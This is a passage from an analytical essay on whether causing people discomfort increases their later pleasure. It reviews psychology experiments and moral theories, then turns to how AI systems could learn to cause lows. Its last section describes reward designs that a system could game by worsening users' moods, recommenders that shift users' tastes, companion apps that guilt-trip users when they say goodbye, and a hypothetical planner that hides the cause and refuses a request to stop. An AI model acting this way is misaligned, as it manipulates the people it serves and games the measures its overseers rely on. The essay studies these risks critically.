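The nature film experiment is the best example for a planner because it had no low point. Some students watched a film about bison and then one about deserts. Others watched half of each film and then the rest of each, so that one film interrupted the other. The students who switched between films rated the whole experience as more enjoyable. As in Baucells and Sarin's example of the two cuisines, alternating between pleasures seems to give people the benefit of a break without depriving them of anything.

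Even the positive results applied only to some viewers and some videos. Adverts made the cartoon less enjoyable for people over 35, whom Nelson and colleagues expected to need less novelty. Adverts also did not improve a fast-paced dance video that people would have kept enjoying without them. Nelson and colleagues suggest that popular television may have become complex enough to stop people tiring of it, in which case breaks would only be a nuisance.

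A much larger replication by Leahy and colleagues in 2019 did not support the effect, according to FORRT's *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, an online record of attempts to repeat the research. They found no significant difference between the interrupted and continuous versions with 380 participants, and a significant difference in the opposite direction when they increased the sample to 1,125.

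The replication had several times as many participants as any of the original studies, so a planner should give it more weight. Its viewers may have been older or less easily bored than American students in the 2000s, which could explain a reversal. If so, a planner would need to know a lot about an audience before interrupting its programmes. The adverts are no longer a good example of how breaks help, though the massage and the nature films may still be.

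### Slower pleasures and curiosity

The evidence for spacing out a pleasure is stronger when the gaps aren't unpleasant. *Hedonomics* (Tu and Hsee, 2018), a review of research on how to arrange pleasures, describes an experiment in which people ate six chocolates during a 20-minute video. Some ate at the pace they thought they would enjoy most, and others had to wait 200 seconds between chocolates. Those who chose their own pace ate faster, got tired of the chocolates sooner and enjoyed the whole experience less.

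Everyone in that experiment ate the same six chocolates and had a video to watch in between. The result strongly supports spreading out a fixed supply, but it doesn't show that anyone benefits from having fewer chocolates.

People may not need the gaps. In another experiment that Tu and Hsee describe, people enjoyed jelly beans of various flavours more when they thought of them by flavour, such as orange or banana, than when they thought of them all as jelly beans. A planner could therefore reduce boredom by pointing out differences between pleasures, without the person having to give anything up.

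In one experiment in the review, Bowen Ruan, Christopher Hsee and Zoe Lu had people read a biography of Albert Einstein. Beforehand, some people thought about ten questions on his life, and others looked at ten pictures of him. Both groups rated how they felt during this preparation and while reading, and a planner maximizing total pleasure needs both ratings. The group given questions was happier over the two stages combined.

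The people who thought about the questions enjoyed the answers more, and while thinking they were no less happy than the people who looked at pictures. Not knowing the answers is a kind of deprivation, and finding them out is a kind of relief, so here people enjoyed relief more without having felt worse beforehand. If curiosity is typical of the deprivations that increase later pleasure, someone maximizing total pleasure would look for ways to make people want something without making the wanting unpleasant.

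### A week without chocolate

Abstinence lasts longer than a break and is closer to what people mean when they say going without makes pleasures sweeter. Quoidbach and Dunn asked 55 students to eat a piece of chocolate in the laboratory and come back a week later for another. In between, 16 ate no chocolate, 18 received about two pounds of it and ate as much as they comfortably could, and 21 got no instructions. At both visits, they rated their mood from 1 to 5 after eating.

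| Week between visits | Days with chocolate | Mood after second tasting | Change since first tasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chocolate | 0.2 | 3.07 | +0.15 |
| No instructions | 3.4 | 2.64 | −0.35 |
| As much as possible | 6.1 | 2.56 | −0.38 |

The students who had gone without chocolate were in a better mood after the second tasting than the others, and they savoured it more. But they enjoyed it only slightly more than they had the week before, and the rise of 0.15 was small enough to be due to chance. Abstinence seems to have kept a repeated treat from becoming less enjoyable, which is a useful effect but a smaller one than its reputation suggests.

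Quoidbach and Dunn didn't ask the students how they felt during the week, so we don't know how much pleasure the abstainers lost by going without chocolate. They gave up about 3.2 days of chocolate and ended up 0.43 points above the students with no instructions. By a rough calculation, they lost more than they gained if chocolate on each of those days would have improved their mood by more than about 0.14 points for as long as the tasting did. The laboratory chocolate improved the abstainers' mood by three times that much compared with the other students' second tasting.

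The students who gave up chocolate may have eaten biscuits instead, in which case they lost less pleasure. The students with unlimited chocolate are a bigger problem for the case for abstinence. They ate it on almost twice as many days as the students with no instructions, and their mood after the second tasting was about the same. If they enjoyed it during the week, they may well have had the most pleasure in total. But they may also have grown sick of it within a few days, and only ratings taken during the week could show whether they did.

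Being told to give up chocolate seems to have led some students to drop out. Of the 23 students told to abstain, 7 (30 percent) came to the first visit but not the second, compared with 2 of the 41 in the other groups. Quoidbach and Dunn found no differences at the first visit between those who left and those who stayed, but the students who found the week hardest may still have been the ones who didn't return. If so, the results leave out how hard their week was, as well as their tasting at the second visit.

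### Rats whose rewards change

Animals can't rate their feelings, but experimenters can change their rewards and observe how keenly they respond. In 1942, the psychologist Leo Crespi trained rats to run along an alley for food. Some started with a large reward and others with a small one, and he then switched them all to the same amount in between. Compared with rats that had always received that amount, those whose reward had shrunk ran more slowly and those whose reward had grown ran faster. He called these effects depression and elation.

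Later researchers reproduced the slump much more reliably than the boost. Charles Flaherty, who studied these effects for decades, often switched rats from a strong sugar solution to a weak one. The switched rats then drank less than rats that had only ever had the weak one, and usually took a few days to recover. Researchers looking for extra drinking after a change for the better often failed to find it.

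One possible reason is that a rat already running or drinking nearly as fast as it can has little room to speed up, so the boost may be there without showing. Running fast for food is also a better sign of wanting it than of enjoying it. With those reservations, the pattern counts against a plan to take a reward away and then restore it, because it is fairly certain that the loss disappoints the rat but uncertain that the rat enjoys the restored reward more.

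### A study that could settle the matter

The experiments are too short and measure too little to support a policy of deliberately causing lows. In most of them, the experimenter picks one or two moments to ask people how they feel, usually just after the low has ended, when they are likely to feel best. The participants also volunteered for the discomfort and knew it would soon be over. Two minutes in cold water probably feels quite different to someone who doesn't know when it will stop.

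A better study would follow the same people through three kinds of week, in random order. They would spend ten minutes each morning in uncomfortably cold water in one week, sitting quietly in another, and doing something they enjoy in the third. Everything else, such as meals and free time, would stay the same. Comparing the cold-water week with the quiet week would show whether the cold water adds pleasure at all, and comparing it with the enjoyable week would show whether it adds more than a maximizer could get by easier means.

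Participants would rate their feelings on a scale with a clear neutral point and room on both sides. They would start when they learned which week was coming, so that dread and anticipation both counted. They would rate their feelings every minute in the water, every few minutes for the next couple of hours, and at random times during the rest of the day. The ratings would continue for some days after each week ended, in case the effects lasted. The researchers would also need to check that a point above neutral stands for as strong a feeling as a point below it, as Charpentier and colleagues did in their follow-up study.

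People who gave up the cold water would keep rating their feelings, and the researchers would include them in the results so that the study didn't cover only people who like cold immersion. Some participants should also continue for a month or more, with different gaps between immersions, to test Solomon's predictions about repetition and spacing.

The effect could be small. Ten minutes at −3 adds up to −30, and feeling just 0.25 points better than usual for the next two hours would offset that. If individual ratings typically vary by about 1.5 points, the researchers would need roughly 570 ratings from those two hours in each kind of week to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. Sixty people giving ten ratings each would provide enough, but ratings from one person tend to resemble each other, so the study should be several times larger. It would still need fewer participants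 than Leahy and colleagues recruited for their study of adverts.

A separate version could test deprivation by withholding a daily pleasure, such as chocolate or a warm room, for several days before restoring it. One group should get the withheld amount later, on top of its usual amount, and another should lose it. Without both groups, the researchers couldn't tell whether people gained from going without or from having more to enjoy afterwards.

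No ethics committee would approve the same study with severe pain or without participants' consent. Even if the mild version showed a gain, a planner could only guess at the effect of anything worse. The cold-water ratings suggest that relief offsets less of the discomfort as the discomfort grows.

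## Whether pain repaid by later pleasure is acceptable

Suppose a study like that found that a mild chill each day added to people's total pleasure. Whether anyone should turn down somebody else's heating would still be a moral question, which we couldn't answer by collecting more ratings.

Suppose a planner controls the heating in one person's house. Every evening, the planner lets the house get cold for half an hour and then lights a fire. The person would otherwise have felt neutral during that half hour, but the cold makes them feel −2 units a minute, or −60 in all. The fire then gives them 90 more units of pleasure than it would have in a warm house. These invented figures already include dread, contrast and relief (counted as a real pleasure), so each evening leaves the person 30 units ahead.

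### One person bears the cost and gets the benefit

Classical hedonists such as Bentham and Henry Sidgwick would accept the cold for the sake of the later pleasure. Hurka explains in *Value Theory* (2014) that, on their view, a pain is exactly as bad as a pleasure of the same intensity is good. Sidgwick also thought that people should care equally about every part of their lives, so it doesn't matter that the cold comes first. The planner would be wrong only if they overlooked something that adds more than 30 units without the cold.

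When a person's pain is repaid by their own later pleasure, a common objection to adding up pleasures doesn't apply, namely that it lets one person suffer for someone else's benefit. There is some reason to think this difference matters. *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (Mathison 2018) describes a case from the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. A healthy young woman will soon develop one of two equally likely impairments: a slight one, which makes it hard to walk more than two kilometres, or a severe one, which keeps her in bed most of the time. She must choose now between a treatment that would cure the slight impairment and one that would make the severe impairment somewhat less bad.

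People are generally indifferent between the treatments, so a stranger choosing for one person could reasonably pick either. But if half of a group will get the slight impairment and half the severe one, Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger has to help those who will be worse off. People in a survey said they would rather treat one person with the severe impairment than a few hundred with the slight one.

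People therefore seem to accept exchanges within one life that they would reject between lives. This difference matters little in Bentham and Sidgwick's theory. If the planner chilled one person and gave the better fire to a neighbour, total pleasure would be the same, and so would their verdict. Pointing out that the same person gets both the cold and the fire is more useful for reassuring people who don't share their theory.

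Dennis McKerlie, whom Mathison also discusses, thinks that even within one life, a benefit matters more when the person is worse off. On this view, warming the person at seven, when they are cold, would matter more than adding the same amount of pleasure at eight, when they are comfortable by the fire. The planner would have to show that 90 units at eight matter more than 60 at seven.

Hedonists can also point to the hardships people choose, such as marathons, fasts and saunas. If it is sensible to run 26 miles for the elation at the end, it seems sensible too to spend half an hour in the cold and then warm up by a fire. But people often choose hardship for reasons other than pleasure. The Guardian's *Hedonism is overrated* mentions getting up in the night to feed a baby, which parents do mainly because the baby is hungry. Many marathon runners would turn down a pill that gave them the same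 elation without the race, because they want to have run it. The sauna is a closer match, since bathers go mostly for how it feels, but they decide when to go in and leave.

### Giving pain more weight

Some hedonists think pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. If it takes w units of pleasure to make up for one unit of pain, the planner's evening scores 90 − 60w, which is positive only if w is below 1.5.

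The parameter w represents how much a feeling of a given strength matters, while λ compares how strongly people feel losses and gains. Someone could feel a £10 loss and a £10 win equally strongly and still think the bad feeling matters more.

The right value of w is hard to determine. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard considers almost exactly the planner's exchange. He imagines adding to his life 30 minutes of being cold and 30 minutes in a warm bath, with the pleasure of the bath as intense as the pain of the cold. If the pair would make his life worse, pain counts for more than pleasure. He can't say confidently whether it would, and he suspects that when he judges the two equally intense, he may already be judging how good and bad they are.

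A planner who relies on ratings has the same difficulty. If someone rates the cold at −2 because it would take two units of pleasure to make up for it, the rating already includes the extra weight w, so multiplying it by w would count that weight twice.

In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld imagines a drug with no side effects that produces joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents. If pleasure and pain mattered equally, giving someone this drug would be as important as giving them an anaesthetic for surgery. Mayerfeld thinks it would clearly be less important.

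Mathison agrees that pain weighs more than pleasure but finds the case inconclusive. The worst pains seem more intense than any pleasure people can feel, so anyone who tries to imagine an equally intense joy probably imagines something weaker. This is less of a problem for a chilly half hour, since many ordinary pleasures are as intense as a slight chill. But the intuition that pain weighs more is also weaker in that case, because hardly anyone thinks of a slight chill the way they think of surgery without an anaesthetic.

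Mayerfeld prefers a test that compares pains only with other pains. He thinks that twelve hours of extreme torture would be worse than a lifetime of bleak, lonely but bearable deprivation. If so, the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. The same doesn't seem true of pleasure, because few people would prefer twelve hours of euphoria to a lifetime of mild pleasure.

The table applies these views to colder and warmer versions of the planner's evening. Its figures rest on the generous assumption that the extra pleasure from the fire grows in proportion to the cold. In the last column, the badness of each minute of pain is the pain's intensity raised to the power 1.5, an exponent chosen only for illustration.

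| Pain per minute | Pain over 30 minutes | Extra pleasure | Net, equal weight | Net, pain counts double | Net, badness rises faster than pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | +15 | −15 | +15 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | +30 | −30 | +5 |
| 4 | 120 | 180 | +60 | −60 | −60 |
| 8 | 240 | 360 | +120 | −120 | −319 |

A planner who gives pain and pleasure equal weight would make the house as cold as possible, while one who counts pain double would leave the heating on. If the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, the best choice is a slight chill of 1 a minute, and a chill above 2.25 does more harm than good.

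*Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Ethics*, offers an explanation for the extra weight, which is that pain drives people to deal with a problem while distracting them from doing so. In the planner's house, the cold makes the person want to get warm and makes it hard to think about anything else, but only the planner can turn up the heating. If much of pain's extra badness comes from what it keeps people from doing, a planner who has already subtracted a spoilt half hour of reading should use a smaller w.

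### Suffering that no pleasure makes up for

For any fixed w, a large enough gain makes the cold worthwhile. Some philosophers deny that a large enough gain can always make up for pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering asks what justifies the assumption that enough good can offset any bad within the same life.

Mayerfeld mostly argues that, within one life, happiness would have to last much longer than equally intense suffering to make up for it. He is sometimes cited for the view that nothing can offset extreme suffering, but his claim that "the bliss of millions cannot justify the lifelong torture of one" is about trade-offs between different people. Others go further than he does and hold that the most extreme suffering matters more than anything else. They would forbid the planner to cause agony for any reward, but they could still allow mild discomfort, such as a chill.

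The difficulty with these views is where to draw the line between pains that enough pleasure could repay and pains that no amount could. Suppose the planner makes the house slightly colder each evening. At some point the cold must cross that line, although the person can barely tell that evening from the one before. Giving pain a weight that rises steeply with its intensity avoids this jump, and it rules out agony just as firmly for any gain the fire could realistically provide.

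Gloor rejects trading pain for later pleasure, even when the pain is only mild cold. In *Tranquilism* (2017), he argues that an experience is bad for someone only if it includes a craving, meaning a felt need for the present moment to be different. In his view, a moment without cravings is as good as it can be. Pleasure helps by removing cravings, but once they are gone, more pleasure doesn't make the moment better.

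By this standard, the person in the warm house already has a perfect half hour if they are content. The cold makes them long for warmth, and the extra pleasure from the fire counts for nothing, whether it is 90 units or 9,000.

Gloor tests the idea by imagining someone lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning. They could walk through the cold for a minute, enjoy two hours of the most intense pleasure of their life, and go back to sleep with no memory of it. He thinks staying in bed would be perfectly fine. The person needn't feel that anything is missing, even though a hedonist would call staying in bed an enormous loss.

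Tranquilism doesn't rule out every induced low, however. If the person usually spent the evening restless and bored, and half an hour of cold left them contentedly absorbed in the fire, the cold might prevent more craving than it caused. Gloor also says that tranquilism is only a theory about the value of experiences, so a person whose considered goal is to enjoy as much pleasure as possible could still choose the cold for that reason. He mentions people who put off eating all day to enjoy a fancy dinner more. He says neuroscience can't tell us whether satisfying the craving is better than never having had it, because that is a question about values.

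Tranquilism's weakness is that it gives pleasure no value of its own. Hurka objects that any such view implies that a life with many intense pleasures and a few mild pains is, on balance, not worth living. Gloor can reply that people's goals matter too, but someone who values their pleasures for how they feel will think he has left out the main point. His view is more persuasive in the planner's case than in general, because it explains why a contented person doesn't need a better fire.

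### Leaky jars and itches

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates compares two men who fill jars with wine, honey and milk, all of which are hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so he can stop worrying once he has filled them. The other man's jars leak, and he has to keep refilling them day and night or suffer terribly. Socrates thinks the first man is happier.

Callicles, an ambitious young Athenian, disagrees. He thinks a man whose jars are full lives like a stone, feeling neither joy nor pain, and that a pleasant life needs as much as possible flowing in. Socrates replies that if a lot flows in, a lot must flow out, so the holes must be large. He compares this life to that of a plover, a bird that was believed to expel water as soon as it drank.

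Callicles thinks people should let their own desires grow as strong as possible and then satisfy them. The planner does something similar to somebody else, cooling a warm house so that the person inside will want warmth and enjoy getting it back.

Hedonists can reply that the leak matters only if it causes more displeasure than the refilling causes pleasure, which the assumed 30-unit gain rules out. Callicles also has a point if a contented life is like a stone's. But Gloor's examples of contentment include being absorbed in work or a game, and a person in a warm house can enjoy either without the planner first making them cold.

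Socrates then asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching it all his life, and Callicles says he could. Most people would hesitate to agree, even if each scratch were slightly more pleasant than the itch was unpleasant.

Part of that reluctance may be a judgement about total pleasure. Endless scratching would become boring and sore, and it would leave no time for anything better. A hedonist can accept all of this. But suppose the scratching never hurts or gets boring, and gives more pleasure than any alternative. Someone who still thinks it a poor life is rejecting hedonism, because they want a life to contain something besides satisfied needs.

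The evenings by the fire that the planner arranges are more like scratching an itch than running a marathon. A runner has trained for months and has something to be proud of, while the person by the fire is back where they were the evening before. This is a reason to think the policy achieves little, and it applies even to someone who lowers their own thermostat. It doesn't show that the planner wrongs anyone, since people are free to spend their evenings on pleasures Socrates would think trivial.

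### Imposing the cold without consent

So far, the person has not been asked to agree to the cold. A hedonist cares about consent only because it affects how people feel. People who have agreed to be cold may mind it less, and people who discover that someone kept them cold on purpose may be angry. If that anger outweighs the policy's net gain of 30 units an evening, the policy fails by the hedonist's own standard. If the planner prevents the anger by blaming a faulty boiler, the hedonist has no remaining objection to the policy.

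Many people would say the secrecy makes matters worse, and that the planner wrongs the person by hurting them without permission, even if the person never finds out and ends up with more pleasure. Hurka describes a similar view, held by some philosophers, that we have a duty to promote a good and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it. The stronger duty can make it wrong to do what would have the best results overall.

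It is sometimes acceptable to cause people pain without their consent. A surgeon may set the broken leg of an unconscious patient, although it will ache for weeks. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin observes that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more morally than providing comparable and often greater benefits. In an earlier article on procreation, she argued that people may cause someone a smaller harm without consent to save them from a greater one, but not simply to make them better off.

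In her example from that article, a rich man drops gold from a plane as a gift to people who are already comfortable, and one block breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and may even admit that he is better off overall, but he still seems to have a complaint. The planner's victim is in the same position, because they were warm and comfortable and the planner hurt them to give them something extra. The same half hour of cold would be easy to justify if the planner let the house get cold to fix a dangerous gas leak.

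W.D. Ross, an earlier critic of utilitarianism, took a more flexible view. According to Mathison, he thought that only a substantially greater amount of pleasure for someone else justified causing a person pain. If the same principle is applied to a single person, a gain of 30 units might not justify the cold, but a much larger gain might.

The planner might argue that the person would agree to the exchange if asked, or that they are glad of it afterwards. Gladness afterwards is weak evidence, because people tend to mind pain less once it is over. Mathison discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a patient who wakes in hospital unsure whether they have already had a painful operation or are still waiting for it. Most people would rather have had it already, although the amount of pain is the same. Someone sitting by the fire is also past the cold, so they may approve of an exchange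 they would have refused beforehand.

Consent also has to last. Suppose the person agrees to half an hour of cold, with the extra pleasure coming only at the end, but after 25 minutes asks the planner to turn the heating back on. At the start, the planner was weighing 60 units of pain against 90 of pleasure, but now only 10 units of pain remain against the same 90. A planner maximizing the net total therefore has more reason to refuse the request than it had to start the cold. Someone who thinks consent matters would stop the cold at once, as a sauna bather can stop the heat by opening the door.

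### Raising the gain

Making the gain enormous is one way to tell whether someone objects to the policy itself or only to the planner's arithmetic. In the table, the mild cold still feels like −2 a minute, and the agonizing cold like −10. The third row assumes that pain short of agony has the same weight as pleasure.

| View | Mild cold, gain of 90 | Mild cold, gain of 9,000 | Agonizing cold, gain of 9,000 | Mild cold, gain of 90, at the person's request |
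|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Pain counts double | reject | accept | accept | a bad bargain |
| Nothing offsets agony | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| Tranquilism | reject | reject | reject | accept if it serves their goals |
| No harm without consent | reject | reject | reject | accept |

People who count pain double object only to the planner's calculation, and would accept the cold if it led to enough pleasure. Tranquilists reject any exchange of craving for pleasure, but they would still weigh the cold against any worse cravings it prevented. Only those who insist on consent object to what the planner does to the person, and they would accept the same cold if the person asked for it.

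A planner unsure which view is right could offer the cold instead of imposing it, keep it mild and let the person stop at any time. Most of these views would accept that, although Socrates would still think it a poor choice. But some people who would have enjoyed the fire more after the cold will refuse, and a cumulative-pleasure maximizer would count each of those refusals as a loss of 30 units.

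## How an AI system could learn to cause lows

A maximizer that counts each refusal as a loss of 30 units can avoid that loss by not asking. Developers could build such a system without meaning to. If they want software to make people feel better, they have to choose something for it to maximize, and some natural choices reward it for causing lows.

One mistake is to count pleasure but not pain. An app that records only smiles and moments of delight measures the gross total of pleasure, which can rise when someone swings between good and bad periods. Another mistake is to reward a system for how much better people feel than before, because it can increase its reward by making them feel worse first.

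A system could also cause lows even if it measured pleasure and pain perfectly. If it maximized the net total without limits on its methods, it would cause a low whenever the later pleasure outweighed the pain, with or without the person's consent. Counting pain would correct an app that had overlooked it, but not a system that already counted it and calculated that the low would raise the total.

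### Scoring the rise in mood

Suppose a company offers weekly sessions with an AI companion and scores each session by the person's mood at the end minus their mood at the start. Without help, the person's mood stays at −2. A session can raise it to +2. The table compares three ways of running ten sessions.

| What the system does | Mood before each later session | Mood after each session | Total score |
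|---|---|---|---|
| Gives help that lasts | +2 | +2 | 4 |
| Gives help that wears off | −2 | +2 | 40 |
| Gives help that wears off, then sends a worrying message before each later session | −4 | +2 | 58 |

Lasting help is best for the person and gets the lowest score. Adding up the sessions shows why:

total score = (final mood − first mood) + total fall in mood between sessions

The score counts every rise during a session but no falls between sessions, so when the person loses a point during the week, the system can earn it again.

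The system can learn to cause lows without planning to. If the company tries several versions and keeps the one with the highest score, it will choose a version whose advice wears off over one whose advice lasts. Learning to send the worrying message is harder, because the system must be able to contact people between sessions and its training must reward it for what happens a week later.

Researchers already reward language models for improvement, though in a form that avoids most of this problem. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give emotional support to simulated users. It represents a user's unmet needs as a distance from zero and rewards each reply by how much it shortens that distance. Rewarding closeness to zero instead would give too much credit for a poor reply to someone already nearly content, and too little for a good reply to someone in great need. With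 the improvement reward, the largest model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 68.9 to 84.2.

Within one conversation, the model can't increase this reward by upsetting the user first. Bringing the distance down from 10 to 4 earns 6. Pushing it up to 14 and then down to 4 loses 4 and earns 10, which is also 6 in total, or less if later rewards count for less. The model can't change the starting distance, because the researchers set it. The problem would arise if a company used the same reward with real people who came back every week and restarted the count at each visit. It would also arise if the reward ignored setbacks, because the detour would then earn 10.

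*EIBench* (2026) likewise rewards replies that make a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, regardless of the final outcome. But it evaluates models only on the overall result, which should expose a model that earns rewards by repairing damage it caused.

Other researchers use measures that don't reward a bad start. In *RLVER* (2025), the reward is the simulated user's emotion score at the end of the conversation. Under that rule, all three ways of running the weekly sessions would earn +2 a session. The system would gain nothing from sending the worrying message unless the contrast made people feel better at the end, but it would also gain nothing from making its help last. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) compares alternative replies to the same conversation. Since every reply has the same starting point, a worse starting point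 gives none of them an advantage.

### When the system can change people's standards

A system that moves someone's baseline changes how that person will judge whatever it does next. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of this problem. A reward function gives a score to each thing that might happen. Most methods for training AI assume that a person has one reward function that never changes. In this model, the reward function depends on the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, all of which the system may affect.

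People also change on their own, so Carroll and colleagues compare what the system does with a policy of inaction. They call the way a person's reward function would develop under inaction its natural evolution. A system influences the person if it changes that development or the likelihood of different developments. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that maximizes it influences the person. If leaving the person alone is among the best policies, there is no such incentive.

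In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's standards at that moment, its total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. They call this objective real-time reward, and it is the closest of their objectives to maximizing cumulative pleasure.

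In a simple class of cases, real-time reward provably creates an incentive to influence people if the system plans far enough ahead. The changed person's average reward must be higher than any average the system could achieve without changing them. Any reward lost at first doesn't matter, because a long enough future outweighs it. In the moving-baseline model, a temporary low doesn't meet this condition, because average feeling approaches zero over a long life whatever the system does. Permanently lowering the baseline does meet it, so a system that can alter baselines directly has a strong incentive to lower them.

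The table shows how a low scores under other objectives for someone whose baseline has settled at 10, with α at 0.5. Over three periods, a system can either leave the person's circumstances at 10 or lower them to 6 for one period. Each score is the sum of circumstances minus baseline, using the person's baseline at the time, at the end or at the start.

| Circumstances | Baseline at the time | Baseline at the end | Baseline at the start |
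|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 10, 10 | −1 | −2.5 | −4 |
| 10, 10, 6 | −4 | +2 | −4 |

Judging everything by the final baseline rewards a low just before the end. The low brings the baseline down to 8, so the person looks back on two ordinary periods as worth +2 each and on the low as only −2. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "final reward". They think training chatbots on human ratings resembles it, because the chatbot can influence raters before they give their opinions.

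A system that uses the starting baseline rejects both lows, but it also ignores real changes in how people feel. If it raised the person's circumstances to 12, it would count +2 in every later period, even after the person had stopped noticing. Carroll and colleagues give a more serious example of a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that judged by his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write, and he would lose 10 per step by his later standards.

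Carroll and colleagues consider several objectives that try to avoid these problems. One uses the standards the person would have developed without the system. If the person would have stayed at 10, this objective also rules out both lows, but it gives the system no credit for helping someone become content with less.

A stricter version of real-time reward forbids the system from changing how people's standards would naturally evolve. In the moving-baseline model, that leaves the system nothing to do, because even a slightly better dinner would shift the baseline.

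A system that considers only the present moment can cause lows by accident, though never for the sake of later pleasure. Given the earlier budget of 12 units over three periods, it would spend everything at once, and the person would feel +12, then −6, then −3, for a total of 3. Spending 2, 4 and 6 instead would give a total of 8.5 with no lows. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about clickbait, which gets attention now and loses people's trust later.

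Developers could also choose one set of standards as correct. They would then have to decide what someone ought to regard as normal, which is a moral judgement.

The most cautious objective, ParetoUD, allows a plan only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every set of standards the person could come to hold. Among those plans, it picks one that can't be improved under some standards without becoming worse under others. This works well in the simplest baseline model, because raising the baseline by 1 lowers every plan's score by the same amount, so the plans rank in the same order whatever the baseline. The system could improve the person's circumstances, but it could worsen them only if it later made up the difference in actual warmth or food.

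Loss aversion brings back the disagreement. Suppose losses count 2.25 times as much as gains (λ = 2.25), and the system can replace two periods at 10 with one at 9 and one at 12. Someone with a baseline of 10 would score the change at −2.25 + 2, or −0.25, and prefer inaction, which scores 0. Someone with a baseline of 8 would score the change at 5 and inaction at 4. Because the change scores below inaction under one of the baselines, the system has to leave things as they are. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction may often be the only policy that passes, and they doubt that any single objective can avoid both unwanted influence and excessive caution.

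### Adaptation in recommendations and advertising

Recommendation systems could use adaptation because they choose what people see next. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) simulates how people's tastes might respond to these choices. In its model of hedonic adaptation, a person's preferences drift back to a fixed baseline whatever the system recommends, so showing someone dull videos wouldn't make the next good one more enjoyable.

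Lows appear in another of their models, in which people come to like content that is better than they expected and dislike content that is worse. Suppose the system always recommends whatever it predicts the person will rate highest. At first the person likes it more each time, but their expectations rise until it no longer surprises them. A slight disappointment then weakens their interest, which makes the next recommendation even more disappointing, until they are completely bored. Once their expectations have fallen far enough, something else can please them and the cycle starts again.

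This system would cause regular lows in people without aiming to. But Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature and suggest the pattern may reveal a fault in their model.

They also show how a system can do well on familiar measures by changing people. In this simulation, people come to like whatever they see often. The system shows only content in the direction their tastes are already moving, which pushes them further that way. It achieves higher ratings and more variety than a standard method, even though it limits what people can see. If tastes stayed fixed, it would do worse. A company that looked only at ratings and variety would prefer this system and might not notice that the system was changing users' tastes.

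*Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) uses similar psychology to decide when to show adverts. In its model, each advert's value is a benefit that depends on how many adverts came before it, minus a penalty for earlier adverts that the viewer hasn't got over. The penalty from an advert shown t minutes earlier is proportional to δᵗ, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is close to 1, the irritation lasts a long time. For a fixed number of adverts, the best schedule has the smallest sum of these penalties over all pairs of adverts.

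The best schedule usually isn't evenly spaced. Suppose a company wants to show four adverts in an hour. The model gives these times, rounded to the nearest minute:

| δ per minute | Best times for four adverts, in minutes |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0, 20, 40, 60 |
| 0.98 | 0, 10, 50, 60 |
| 0.99 | 0, 0, 60, 60 |

An advert at either end has others on only one side, so the best schedule moves adverts towards the ends as the irritation lasts longer. The gain can be small, since with δ at 0.98, spacing them evenly increases the total penalty by less than 3 percent.

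Like Baucells and Sarin's plan for pleasures that satiate, the schedule puts more at the beginning and end than in the middle. If a pleasure wore people out in the same way, a maximizer could use the formula to space it without causing pain. But Darmasubramanian and colleagues maximize the advertiser's reward, which might be purchases or engagement, so viewers' irritation matters only to the extent that it reduces that reward.

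### What deployed systems have done

There appears to be no published evidence that a deployed system has lowered people's moods to profit from their recovery. The closest cases involve systems or designs meant to keep people engaged, a different goal from giving them pleasure. Someone may stay in a conversation out of guilt, and a system designed to make them happy might encourage them to leave and see a friend.

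*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In 37 percent of 1,200 farewells, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

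People stayed because they were angry or curious, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app. An app that provokes anger to prolong a conversation is causing a low, but the anger itself keeps the person talking, so the person doesn't need to feel better afterwards. A system that maximizes cumulative pleasure would count the anger as a loss.

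An older proposal for video games looks more like a policy of causing lows. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to choose opponents so that as few players as possible stop playing. In data from a popular Electronic Arts game, 3.7 percent of players who had just won three matches stopped for at least a week, compared with 2.7 percent or less of those who had lost two and then won one. A system that detected this pattern might arrange two losses before a win.

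But players can also quit after each loss. After two wins and a loss, 4.9 percent stopped. If about 4.7 percent stop after the second loss, as they did after similar sequences, roughly 88 of every 100 players remain after two losses and then a win, compared with 89 after three wins. The losses look useful only if the company ignores the players who left before the win. The company can't let everybody win, though, because each match needs a loser.

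Chen and colleagues tested their method in simulations based on the game's data, so their results don't show that Electronic Arts used it on players. The figures also don't show that the pattern of wins and losses caused people to keep playing, because players who win often may differ in other ways from those who don't. And people who keep playing may not be enjoying themselves.

### Optimizing for well-being

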